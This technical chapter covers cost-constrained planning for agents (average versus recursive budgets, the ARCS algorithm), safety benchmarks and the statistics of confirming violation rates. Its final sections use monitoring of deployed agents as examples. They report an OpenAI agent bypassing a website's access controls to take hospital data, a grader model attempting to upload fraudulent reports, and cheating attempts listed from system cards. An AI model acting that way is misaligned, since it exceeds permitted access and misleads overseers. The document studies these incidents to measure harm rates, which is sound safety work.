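A budget on expected cost limits an average calculated before the run starts. As the agent learns more during the run, its expected cost may rise well above the budget. Ho and colleagues showed that an optimal policy for a constrained POMDP may then continue as planned, even when the agent has an alternative that would stay within the budget. They call this stochastic self-destruction.

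### Overspending after bad news

Their proof uses a simplified version of the rover's choice, with a budget of 5 and no discounting. At the start, the rover can take route B, which earns 10 and has an expected cost of 5. In the original story, tunnel B has no rocks and no cost. The rover can also move up to tunnel A at no cost and take a sensor reading there. Entering the tunnel then earns 12, with an expected cost of 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. The rover can still turn away after the reading and stay within the budget, but it earns less.

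The two readings are equally likely, so always entering A still has an expected cost of 5, the same as route B. Entering A earns a higher reward, so the optimal policy is to move up to A and enter regardless of the sensor reading. In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters A after a reading that raises the expected cost to 8.

This is correct under the definition of a constrained POMDP. The constraint covers only the average cost from the starting belief, and the low-cost "clear" runs offset the high-cost "rocky" ones. Ho and colleagues stress that the behavior comes from the formulation, not from any particular algorithm. Ruling out random choices doesn't prevent it, since this policy makes none.

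The rarer an event is, the less the constraint limits the agent's behavior after it. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, illustrate this with a person who may be broke at most 30% of the time on average and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If the person loses, the best permitted choice leaves 10 percentage points of the limit unused. With a 1% chance of winning, losing is 99 times as likely, so a winner can use $99 \times 10 = 990$ extra percentage points without changing the average. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the limit no longer restricts a winner, and the optimal plan is to squander the money. Similarly, if an agent sees a warning in 1% of its runs and leaves one unit of budget unused in each of the others, it may go 99 units over budget after the warning.

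### Why replanning gives a different answer

Many agents replan after each observation, computing a new policy from their current belief. If the rover replans after a "rocky" reading and still has a budget of 5, it is not allowed to enter A and turns away. It would have done better to take route B at the start, since it moved up to A only because the first plan had it entering every time. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, replanning earned 6.12 points per run, less than either route B or the original plan. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) describes the general mistake as planning without accounting for the constraint being enforced again in later planning sessions.

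Without a constraint, an agent with a correct model gains nothing by replanning. Under Bellman's principle of optimality, whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are also optimal from the resulting state. Dynamic programming relies on this to work backwards from the end of a problem. The principle fails under a constraint on expected cost, because how much of its budget the rover may use after "rocky" depends on how much it would have used after "clear", even though "clear" can no longer happen. The rover therefore has reason to revise its plan later, which means the plan is not time consistent.

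Moshe Haviv described the problem for constrained MDPs in 1996, with an example in which averaging makes the agent too cautious. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half of all runs lead to a region where it unavoidably spends 20% of its time in them. In the other half, it chooses between a reward of 10 per step and a reward of 20 per step, and the higher reward means spending 10% of its time in bad states. Choosing the higher reward would bring the average across runs to 15%, so the agent must take the lower one. If it had started at this choice, it could have taken the higher reward, because 10% is within the limit.

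Haviv proposed requiring every run to meet the limit, but in his own example no policy can do that. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what the agent can still influence, which would leave out the unavoidable region. They also show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes during the run. For the rover, the limit after a "rocky" reading becomes $(5 - 0.5 \times 2)/0.5 = 8$, which equals the expected cost of entering.

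*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) turns this idea into a planning method for systems with visible state. The planner treats the budget as part of the state and may shift it between possible outcomes, provided the shifts average zero. The rover's budget would rise by 3 after "rocky" and fall by 3 after "clear". If the rover then replans with a budget of 8, it reaches the same decision as before. A fixed Lagrange multiplier doesn't achieve this, because its correct value depends on the starting state and the original budget.

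Replanning can therefore be consistent under a constraint on average cost, as long as the agent doesn't reset its budget to 5. But the rover still enters the tunnel after a "rocky" reading, and a designer who objects to that has to change the constraint.

### A remaining budget for every history

Ho and colleagues change it by giving the agent a remaining budget $d(h)$ after every history $h$. It starts at $d$. When the agent has belief $b$ and takes action $a$, the remaining budget for the next history $h'$ is

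$$d(h') = \frac{d(h) - C(b,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $C(b,a)$ is the expected cost of the action. At every history the agent can reach, its expected future cost must be no more than $d(h)$. They call the resulting problem a recursively constrained POMDP.

Dividing by $\gamma$ restates the remaining budget in the units of the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 5, an action with an expected cost of 2 leaves $3/0.9$, or about 3.3. The division also makes the budget grow while the agent waits. After five zero-cost steps, a budget of 5 grows to about 8.5, which is enough to enter A after a "rocky" reading. Leaving costs undiscounted prevents waiting from loosening the limit.

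In the original two-tunnel story, where A is worth 4 points more than B and the rover must take one reading, the two constraints lead to quite different policies:

| Budget | Expected cost, average constraint | Extra reward, average constraint | Expected cost, recursive constraint | Extra reward, recursive constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
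| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the recursive constraint, the budget limits the expected cost of each informed decision. With a budget of 1, the rover must not enter even after a "clear" reading, because the expected cost is then 2. A budget derived from an acceptable rate of harm across many runs is therefore too strict if the designer reuses it here without adjustment.

Coin tosses no longer help, because every action the policy might choose has to be acceptable by itself. With a budget of 5, entering after half of the "rocky" readings has an expected cost of 4 at the moment of the reading, which is within the budget. But if the coin then lands on "enter", the remaining budget falls from 5 to −3, and nothing the rover does later can bring it back. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the constraints, some deterministic policy is optimal.

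They also prove that Bellman's principle holds again if the planner treats the belief and the remaining budget together as the state. The state must include the budget because two histories can lead to the same belief with different amounts remaining. Dynamic programming then converges to the best reward, but only if its initial values correctly separate states that have an admissible policy from those that don't.

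The constraint still limits expected cost, so a rover that enters after a "clear" reading may hit rocks. The recursive constraint rules out entering when the expected cost under the rover's belief is already over the limit.

### How ARCS searches for a policy

Ho and colleagues solve these problems with an algorithm called ARCS, for Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search. It first computes a fallback policy that makes the expected cost as low as possible. It then builds a tree in which each node holds a belief, a remaining budget, and upper and lower bounds on the reward and cost from there on. It repeats three steps:

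1. Add new nodes, choosing actions and observations partly at random and partly where the reward looks promising and is still uncertain.
2. Update the bounds from the new nodes back to the root, choosing at each node the best action whose cost is sure to fit the remaining budget.
3. Remove nodes where even the lowest possible cost is too high, and actions that are certainly worse than an admissible alternative.

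ARCS stops only when it has proved that its policy stays within the remaining budget forever and that the reward is within a chosen distance of the best possible.

However, ARCS may never stop searching. At the edge of the search tree, it relies on the fallback policy and must show that this policy will stay within the remaining budget. It can do this if the fallback's expected future cost is zero, or if its highest one-step cost, repeated forever, fits the budget. If that highest cost is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the total is at most $0.1/0.05 = 2$, so a remaining budget of 2 is enough. With a remaining budget of 1, ARCS can guarantee the constraint for only 13 steps, even if the fallback's real cost is far lower. It then has to search deeper, and in some problems no finite depth is enough. A user can stop ARCS early and get its best policy so far, along with the number of steps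 for which the constraint is guaranteed to hold. The current version handles only one kind of cost.

### What the experiments found

The experiments compare ARCS with column generation, which finds the best mixture of policies under an average budget, and with a version of column generation that replans at every step using the updated belief and remaining budget. A run counts as a violation if its remaining budget becomes negative. The test problems include the counterexample, Tunnels (a larger version of the cave), and RockSample, in which a rover on a grid decides which rocks of uncertain value to sample.

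| Problem (budget) | Violations, column generation | Reward, column generation | Violations, replanning | Reward, replanning | Reward, ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample (5) | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tunnels (1) | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| RockSample, 4×4 grid, 4 rocks (1) | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 5×5 grid, 7 rocks (1) | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
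| RockSample, 7×7 grid, 8 rocks (1) | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |

ARCS had no violations in any of these problems. Column generation had many, and so did a second method designed for average budgets, with rates between 30% and 49%. This supports the claim that the formulation causes the violations. Replanning lowered the reward in every problem in the table except the largest, where the difference is well within the margin of error.

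However, the violation rate measures how often a method breaks a rule that ARCS is designed to enforce and column generation is not. It doesn't measure damage. In the counterexample, ARCS takes route B and has an average cost of 5.00, about the same as column generation's 5.19. (The coded version uses an 85% accurate sensor, so the expected costs after the two readings are 8.5 and 1.5.) In the smallest RockSample problem, both methods have an average cost of about 0.5, but ARCS gets over a third less reward.

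ARCS reduced harm in Tunnels, where three tunnels offer rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and contain rocks with probabilities of 80%, 40% and zero, respectively. Column generation took the most dangerous tunnel in 51% of runs, even after observing rocks, and the middle one in the rest. ARCS never entered the most dangerous tunnel and chose between the other two based on what it observed. Its average cost was 0.44, compared with 1.01 for column generation, and its reward was 36% lower.

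Some of the lost reward comes from the search rather than the stricter constraint. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget to 1,000, so that it no longer limited the policy, ARCS found the best known policy on the 4×4 grid. On the 5×5 grid it reached 14.9 in five minutes, while a standard planner without constraints reached 23.9. The loss on the 4×4 grid therefore probably comes from the constraint, but on the 7×7 grid the two causes are hard to separate. On an 11×11 grid with about 248,000 states, neither ARCS nor column generation found a policy in five minutes that was better than going straight to the exit.

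Large problems usually require planning during the run. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* adapts a tree search that uses a single Lagrange multiplier for the whole problem, giving each history its own multiplier instead. This improved the search and led to safer outcomes in a toy example and two large problems.

### Limiting only what lies ahead

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (November 2026), Gan and Mandal proposed a related constraint for agents that see the state. After every reachable history, the expected future cost must stay below a threshold that depends only on the current state, regardless of past costs. In one of their examples, a robot reaches a narrow passage near people, and the risk of a collision from that point on should be acceptable, however safe or dangerous the trip has been so far.

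The constraint also treats chance differently from the one ARCS enforces. Applied to the rover's beliefs with a threshold of 5, it would allow the rover to enter A after 62.5% of "rocky" readings, since $0.625 \times 8 = 5$. The check happens before the random choice, and once the rover has crossed the tunnel, the cost has already been incurred.

Gan and Mandal found that memory makes this problem easier to solve. Finding even an approximately optimal policy that depends only on the current state is NP-hard, and such a policy may get less reward than one that uses the history. For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time algorithm with small tolerances on reward and cost. For each state, it starts with a grid of candidate pairs of future reward and future cost, and removes pairs that no permitted behavior can achieve until no more can be removed. The agent then only has to remember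 which pair it is aiming for. The grid grows exponentially with the number of separate costs. They demonstrate the algorithm with only four states and five actions, and a problem with hidden state has far more beliefs than that.

An anytime constraint instead limits the actual running total of costs. McMahan and Zhu showed in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the best policy then has to keep track of the costs so far. The constraint is therefore hard to apply when the agent can't observe those costs.

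### Which requirement calls for which constraint

The case for the original formulation is strongest when one operator bears all the costs over many runs. A company that replaces rover wheels cares about the yearly total, which over many runs will be close to its expected value. The company gains nothing by forbidding high-cost decisions in "rocky" runs if low-cost "clear" runs offset them. For a given average cost, no policy under the recursive constraint can earn more than the best policy under the average constraint. If the company thinks 4 extra points aren't worth an expected cost of 8, it can lower the budget or add a modest penalty to the reward. With an average budget of 1, the rover already stays out of A after every "rocky" reading.

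That defense is much weaker when each run affects a different person, who gains nothing from a low average. For example, the file-cleaning agent might have good evidence that one customer's file is still needed and delete it anyway because its other jobs left room in the budget. A requirement such as "do not act when the evidence points to serious harm" applies to each decision, so it needs a recursive constraint.

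The recursive constraint has its own serious flaw, since it can reward an agent for avoiding information. Suppose the budget is 5 and the sensor reading is optional. A rover that doesn't look has an expected cost of exactly 5 in tunnel A, so it may always enter, and it earns 4 extra points. A rover that looks may enter only after a "clear" reading and earns 2. The best policy is therefore not to look, and the rover hits rocks in half of all runs, as often as under the policy that Ho and colleagues object to. Under the average constraint, a free reading can never reduce the reward, because the rover may ignore it. A designer who chooses the recursive constraint should make important checks compulsory.

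An unfavorable observation can also rule out every available action. If tunnel A were the only way out of the cave, a "rocky" reading would leave the rover with no permitted action, even if its earlier actions were all permitted. The designer then needs a fallback rule, such as taking the action with the lowest expected cost.

Many safety requirements limit both the overall rate of harm and the risk the agent may knowingly take in any one case. The rover, for example, could have an average budget of 1 and a limit of 5 on the expected cost after any reading. Entering only after "clear" meets both limits, because the expected cost is 1 at the start and 2 after the reading. Gan and Mandal's thresholds can express this combination when the state is visible, because the starting state can have a stricter threshold than the rest.

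## Measuring whether a trained agent meets its budget

Guarantees about planning and learning algorithms depend on conditions that a designer usually can't check, such as a correct model of the environment. To find out whether a particular trained agent meets its budget, someone has to run it many times and add up the costs. Researchers have done this on shared benchmarks since 2019, but mostly in simulators, with loose budgets and few test runs.

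### Safety Gym

Safety Gym has 18 environments with costs. In each, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The hazards change position before every run, so the agent can't memorize a safe route. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25 unsafe steps per run. They recommended three measurements:

- the final policy's average reward per run
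- the final policy's average cost per run, for comparison with the budget
- the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps

The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, so it includes the harm an agent does while it learns. With 1,000-step episodes, a budget of 25 corresponds to a rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long training run can hide a high early rate. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and an agent acts unsafely in 10% of its first million steps and 1% of the next nine million. Its cost rate is 0.019, which is within the limit, although its rate over the first million steps was four times the limit.

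They compared two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 method that computes a new penalty weight from scratch at every update. To average over environments, they divided each result by PPO's. For violations, they used only the cost above the budget:

$$\text{violation score} = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

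| Algorithm | Reward | Violation score | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |

In an environment where PPO has an average cost of 75, CPO's score would correspond to a cost of about 55 and PPO-Lagrangian's to about 26. CPO earned over twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. CPO's failure to meet the constraint contradicts the results in the paper that introduced the algorithm. Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that each could achieve better results than those reported.

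The small scores of the Lagrangian methods may not reflect any real violation. The formula counts measurements above the budget but not those below it, so an agent whose true cost is exactly 25 gets a positive score on average. A low score can also mean the agent does very little. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian agents scored about 0.02, but PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned only 5% as much as PPO.

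### Agents that see only camera images

The agents in that comparison received direct sensor readings about nearby objects. Hogewind and colleagues instead gave theirs a small camera image, which doesn't show what is behind the robot or an obstacle. Their method, Safe SLAC, takes the learned description of the hidden state mentioned earlier and adds two networks, called critics, that predict future reward and future cost. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on cost.

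The cost critic's predictions were too biased to set the multiplier, and the agent didn't learn safe behavior when the multiplier depended on them. Safe SLAC therefore adjusts the multiplier using the costs the agent actually incurs in each training run, and uses the critic only to train the policy to avoid actions with high predicted costs.

Hogewind and colleagues tested the method in six Safety Gym environments with the usual cost budget of 25. Its average cost was within budget in all of them except the one with the four-legged robot, where it was slightly over. Tripling the multiplier's step size brought that cost within budget but reduced the reward. In the box-pushing task, the agent was safe but got little reward, because the box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it. Agents with direct sensor readings did much better there.

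Training in a simulator can provide information that the agent won't have later. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this information to the critics, which are needed only during training, while the policy acts on camera images alone. The method learns two models of the environment, one from images and one from the simulator's true state, and runs them in parallel for 15 imagined steps. The policy chooses actions using the first model, and the critics evaluate them using both. The method also trains the image-based model to produce internal representations similar to those of a version that sees the true state. This part of the method accounted for most of the improvement.

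On a benchmark with simulated walking robots, the method with the extra information earned an average reward of 10.7, compared with 4.5 for a similar method without it. The average costs were about the same, at 4.6 and 4.2, so the extra information made the agent more capable but not safer in these tests. Training took 28% longer with the extra information.

Huang and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that agents without the extra information underestimate risk. But the theorem compares the best values an agent could reach with and without seeing the state. It doesn't show that a correct belief gives the wrong cost for a given policy, and the rover's estimates were right on average.

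It is unclear whether PIGDreamer met its budget of 2 unsafe steps per run. The paper describes the cost as nearly zero, but its tables give quite different costs for the same tasks:

| Task | Cost in the comparison with older methods | Cost in the comparison with a teacher-student method | Cost in the comparison of ways to imagine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reach goals | 4.2 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Racing car, reach goals | 6.8 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
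| Point robot, press buttons | 12.5 | 2.01 | – |
| Point robot, push a box | 0.4 | 1.15 | – |

The agent exceeded its budget in three of the four tasks according to the first column, but according to the other columns it met the budget or exceeded it by 0.01. The older methods had average costs between 25 and 39, but their budget was 25, so we can't conclude from these figures that they are worse at meeting a budget. Each evaluation used only ten runs of the agent. If an agent has a 10% chance of a cost of 20 in each run and no cost otherwise, its expected cost is 2, but all ten test runs will have zero cost about 35% of the time.

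### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a bed" and outputs movements for a robot. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA with a Lagrangian method in a simulator with 150,000 indoor scenes. They counted a violation when the robot got stuck in a corner, hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaged fragile objects, knocked over something unstable or touched dangerous equipment.

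The baselines were FLaRe, which trains the same kind of model for task success alone, and a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty on cost.

| Task | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Cost, FLaRe | Success, fixed penalty | Cost, fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 87% | 1.85 | 82% | 12.4 | 75% | 4.8 |
| Pick up an object | 93% | 0.37 | 91% | 7.1 | 92% | 7.5 |
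| Find and fetch an object | 64% | 8.1 | 61% | 43.4 | 45% | 18.2 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84% with no loss of success. The training scenes mattered as much as the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model in simple one-room scenes without the dangerous features, its cost in the search task was 5.0, higher than with the fixed penalty.

Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost after training, which gives 2.32 for the search task, rather than deriving it from a safety requirement. They defend this as a common practice that avoids an arbitrary number. But it makes the budget depend on how unsafe the baseline is, and a robot that meets the budget may still average two violations per search.

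*SafeVLA* includes a test outside simulation, whereas Safe SLAC and PIGDreamer were simulation studies. Zhang and colleagues ran the pick-up task on a physical two-armed robot and report, with video, that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. The robot relied on a separate program to convert its camera images into object positions. The test shows that the learned behavior can work on real hardware, but not how often it fails, because their description of the test doesn't include the number of runs or a measured cost.

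More recent papers control a VLA's cost in other ways. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that Lagrangian training on expected cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It trains the model to pursue reward inside a region the model has learned to classify as safe, and to recover near the edge of that region. Across five benchmarks, its cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the cost constraint but predicts future costs with a model that generates video of what the robot's actions would cause. This avoids unsafe behavior during training, but the constraint then applies to predicted costs, which may be as biased as Safe SLAC's.

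*VLSA* (2025) objects that training alone does not enforce the limit while the robot is working, and adds a separate safety layer to do so. Measuring costs on real robots is slow. At six minutes per run, 3,000 runs would keep one robot busy for 300 hours. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that physical trials are also expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences.

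### How many clean runs a budget needs

Suppose an agent has the same probability $p$ of a violation in every run, and the runs are independent. It completes $n$ runs without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. A clean test is good evidence against any $p$ that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest $p$ that remains plausible is therefore

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

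because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. To confirm a budget of 0.001 with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 3,000 clean runs. The confidence level describes the test: it passes an agent that is over budget at most 5% of the time.

The file-cleaning agent does 3,000 jobs in about seven hours. Checking the stricter budget of one lost file in 300,000 runs requires 900,000 clean runs, or 90 days of normal operation. Checking the robot's SIL 2 limit of $10^{-7}$ per six-minute run requires 30 million clean runs, which would take a single robot over 340 years.

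An agent can be well within its budget and still fail such a test. If its true rate is 0.0005, half the budget, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. A longer test that tolerates a few violations is fairer to a good agent and just as strict with a bad one:

| Violations allowed | Runs needed to confirm a rate below 0.001 | Chance that an agent with a rate of 0.0005 passes |
|---|---|---|
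| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

The designer has to choose a row before starting. If they plan for 3,000 clean runs, see a violation and then extend the test to 4,750 runs, they give a bad agent a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Testing several agents and keeping one that passes has the same effect, so the chosen agent needs a fresh test. For example, if five agents each cause harm in 1% of runs and the designer tests each one 100 times, there is a 90% chance that at least one has a clean record.

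The rule also bounds the probability that a run contains a violation, not the expected number of violations. For the robot that can spend 50 unsafe steps in a ditch, 3,000 clean runs show only that the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most 0.05. Lowering that bound to 0.001 would take 150,000 clean runs.

Published tests are often much smaller than this. Zhang and colleagues report that their training eliminated runs with a cost above 10. Their reported correlations between cost and success imply that they tested about 190 runs. If none of those runs cost more than 10, up to 1.6% of all runs still could. The result is an improvement on FLaRe, whose worst runs cost 35 times as much, but it doesn't prove that severe failures are gone.

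### Costs of different sizes

When costs vary, the designer has to estimate an average. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on the error that holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and some maximum $C$. After $n$ independent runs, the probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{C^2}\right).$$

Setting this to 5% gives $n = 3C^2/(2\varepsilon^2)$. With a maximum cost $C$ of 100 and a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the designer needs about 1.5 million runs. Guarding against both overestimates and underestimates takes 1.84 million. The number of runs grows with the square of the maximum cost, so 15,000 are enough for the rover, whose cost is at most 10, with the same margin.

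Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it allows for the worst distribution. If the designer knows how much costs vary, far fewer runs may do. The risky policy from earlier, which costs 100 in 1% of runs, has a standard deviation of about 10. The usual normal approximation then gives a margin of 0.1 after about 27,000 runs. But a designer who doesn't know the standard deviation has to estimate it from the same test, and a small test can miss the harm completely. The probability that 100 runs contain no harmful one is

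$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

In 37% of tests, no run is harmful, so the measured average cost and standard deviation are both zero and the agent looks perfectly safe. In another 37%, one run is harmful and the measured average equals the true cost of 1. In the remaining 26%, the measured average is at least 2. A designer with a budget of 0.5 would accept this agent in 37% of tests, although its true cost is twice the budget.

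Testing known dangers separately requires far fewer runs. Suppose a folder contains the only copy of a contract in 1% of jobs. If a file-cleaning agent completes 300 test jobs with such a folder and never deletes the contract, we can be about 95% confident that it deletes contracts in at most 1% of these jobs, or 0.0001 of all jobs. Confirming this with ordinary jobs would take 30,000 runs without a deletion. The method requires knowing how common the situation is, and it cannot detect dangers that nobody thought to test.

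### Why a good test result may not hold in the field

All these formulas assume that the test runs resemble the runs after deployment. *SafeVLA* shows how easily a passing result can turn into a failing one. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search task with changes that the model had not trained on:

| Condition | Success | Cost (budget 2.32) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 1.85 |
| Different lighting | 83% | 2.49 |
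| Different materials | 84% | 2.98 |
| Different colors | 80% | 3.10 |
| All three | 82% | 3.21 |

They conclude that the safety benefits largely survive, and the cost is still far below FLaRe's, but it exceeded the budget in every changed condition. The success rate fell by at most six points while the cost rose by between 34% and 73%, so an operator who watched only the success rate would have had little warning of the overrun.

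The mix of hidden states can also change while the environment stays the same. Suppose the rover enters tunnel A only after a "clear" reading. In caves where half the tunnels are rocky, its expected cost is 1. Where 80% are rocky, it rises to $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.6$. The rover's belief is also wrong there, because it still implies an expected cost of 2 after a "clear" reading when the true average is 5. The operators can detect this change without seeing any damage, because the share of "rocky" readings rises from 50% to 68%.

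For an agent that works in several places, the overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in each place. If 1% of the file-cleaning agent's test jobs come from the legal department, where its rate is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the measured rate is about 0.002. If legal jobs later make up 10% of the total, the rate rises to 0.011 even though the agent hasn't changed. A designer who has measured each department separately can calculate the new rate in advance.

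Repeated runs may also share conditions that later change, so 3,000 runs in one morning are closer to a single observation of that morning's conditions than to 3,000 independent ones. If an agent fails only on the one day in 1,000 when the format of file dates changes, it will pass a test of any size on a normal day. Spreading the test over 30 days gives only about a 3% chance of including the bad day.

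Unrecorded harm is another problem. If the log records only a quarter of violations, 3,000 clean records are consistent with a true rate of 0.004, and confirming a rate of 0.001 takes 12,000 clean records. Unreliable automated judges make this worse. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website after bypassing the site's access controls. A second AI model graded the agent's work and did not consistently flag this behavior. In another case, on October 6, the grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

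Finally, the reported cost may not be the cost of the deployed agent. This is true of guarantees for the average policy over training and of some benchmark figures. Ray and colleagues averaged PPO's reference costs over the last five rounds of training, and Hogewind and colleagues averaged their results over the last five evaluations. Averaging reduces noise, but it can hide a policy that swings between two extremes. The rover's multiplier method alternates between costs of 5 and 1, so its last five evaluations would average 2.6 or 3.4. Averages over several training runs can mislead in the same way. Three agents with costs of 10, 10 and 40 average 20, which is within a budget of 25, but a company that deploys the third agent will far exceed that budget.

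### What monitoring has to log

Because conditions change, the designer has to keep measuring after deployment. The most important entry in the log is also the dullest: the runs in which nothing went wrong. Without them, nobody can calculate a rate. A useful log contains:

- every run, with its length and a fixed definition of what counts as one run
- the version of the agent, including its instructions, tools and safety filters
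- conditions that may affect the risk, such as the department or the lighting
- what the agent observed and did, so that investigators can look again later
- every harmful event, with its severity, when it happened, when someone discovered it and how
- every time a person or a filter stopped the agent

Recording the actions that safeguards stop lets the company separate the agent's own behavior from the safeguards' effect. If a filter blocks nine harmful deletions for every one that gets through, replacing the filter could raise the rate of completed harmful deletions tenfold.

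The discovery date matters because recent runs look safer than they are. An employee may take 30 days to ask for a missing file, so the company shouldn't yet count yesterday's jobs as harmless. The delay can be much longer. All four cases that OpenAI added to its list in mid-October happened in June, and Forlini reports that the company learned of three of them only in August or September. Anyone who calculated June's rate at the end of that month would have missed those three.

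Audits can help estimate how much harm a monitor misses. Suppose the company examines every job that its monitor flags, plus a random 1% of the others. Each harmful job found in the random sample represents about 100 harmful unflagged jobs. If the company does 10,000 jobs in a day and the auditors find two harmful ones among the flagged jobs and one among the 100 or so sampled, the best estimate is 102 harmful jobs, not three. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single finding in the sample, but the company couldn't estimate the missed harm from flagged jobs alone. OpenAI offers developers a monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and that a flag doesn't prove the agent disobeyed its instructions.

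The time needed to detect a problem from the log depends on how many events the log contains. If the budget allows 10 violations a day, an alarm that goes off above 20 gives a false warning less than once a year, provided violations are independent. If the rate doubles, the alarm goes off within two or three days on average. If the rate rises by only a fifth, to 12 a day, it takes almost three months. Monthly totals are better for detecting an increase this small, because chance variation around an expected 300 violations is unlikely to produce 360.

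When harm is rare, an overrun takes much longer to detect from the log. If the company tolerates one lost file a month, an alarm at four or more in a month gives few false warnings, but it takes about seven months to detect a doubling of that rate. By then the agent has lost about 14 files. An operator who can't accept this has to rely on safeguards such as backups or a ban on permanent deletion.

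### Incident counts without a number of runs

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents taking unauthorized actions. This figure doesn't give a rate, because Forlini's account of the cases doesn't include the number of runs. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were 100,000 runs, and about one in 53 million if there were a billion. An agent with a budget of 0.0001 per run would be over it at the first rate and, assuming the list is complete, far below it at the second.

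The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard the company looks and when it publishes. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September. A month later the list had grown to 19, but most of the cases dated from May or June, so the increase doesn't show that the agents had become more dangerous in the meantime.

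Even the number of cases depends on what is counted. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned agent activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The number of organizations notified and the number of cases are not interchangeable, because one case may affect several organizations, and a company may notify an organization about something it never publishes as a case.

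OpenAI has published an approximate number of runs for a different group of agents. The company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. About 1,000 sessions triggered a moderate-severity alert, and none triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, about one in every 20,000 to 90,000 sessions triggered a moderate alert.

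This rate is much more informative than a bare count, but it measures alerts rather than harm. Many of the alerts came from employees who were deliberately testing the system, and the monitor may have missed real cases. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is a good sign, but how good depends on the number of reports. If there were ten, the monitor could still be missing up to a quarter of such cases, and it could be missing a larger share of the behavior that employees didn't notice.

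A rate needs the number of harmful runs and the total number of runs from the same group of agents over the same period, so it would also be wrong to divide the 19 cases by these tens of millions of sessions. Several of the published cases happened while OpenAI was training or testing its models. The earlier figure for coding sessions probably left out much of that activity, since the company has only since extended its monitoring to all of it.

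Incident lists can't support comparisons between models either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models. Of these, 13 involve Mythos Preview, seven involve Opus 4.7 and one involves Opus 4.6. These counts depend on how much each model did and how many incidents its card describes, so they don't measure how often each model misbehaves. The list also includes cheating attempts that its compilers picked from over 100 because they found them the most interesting.

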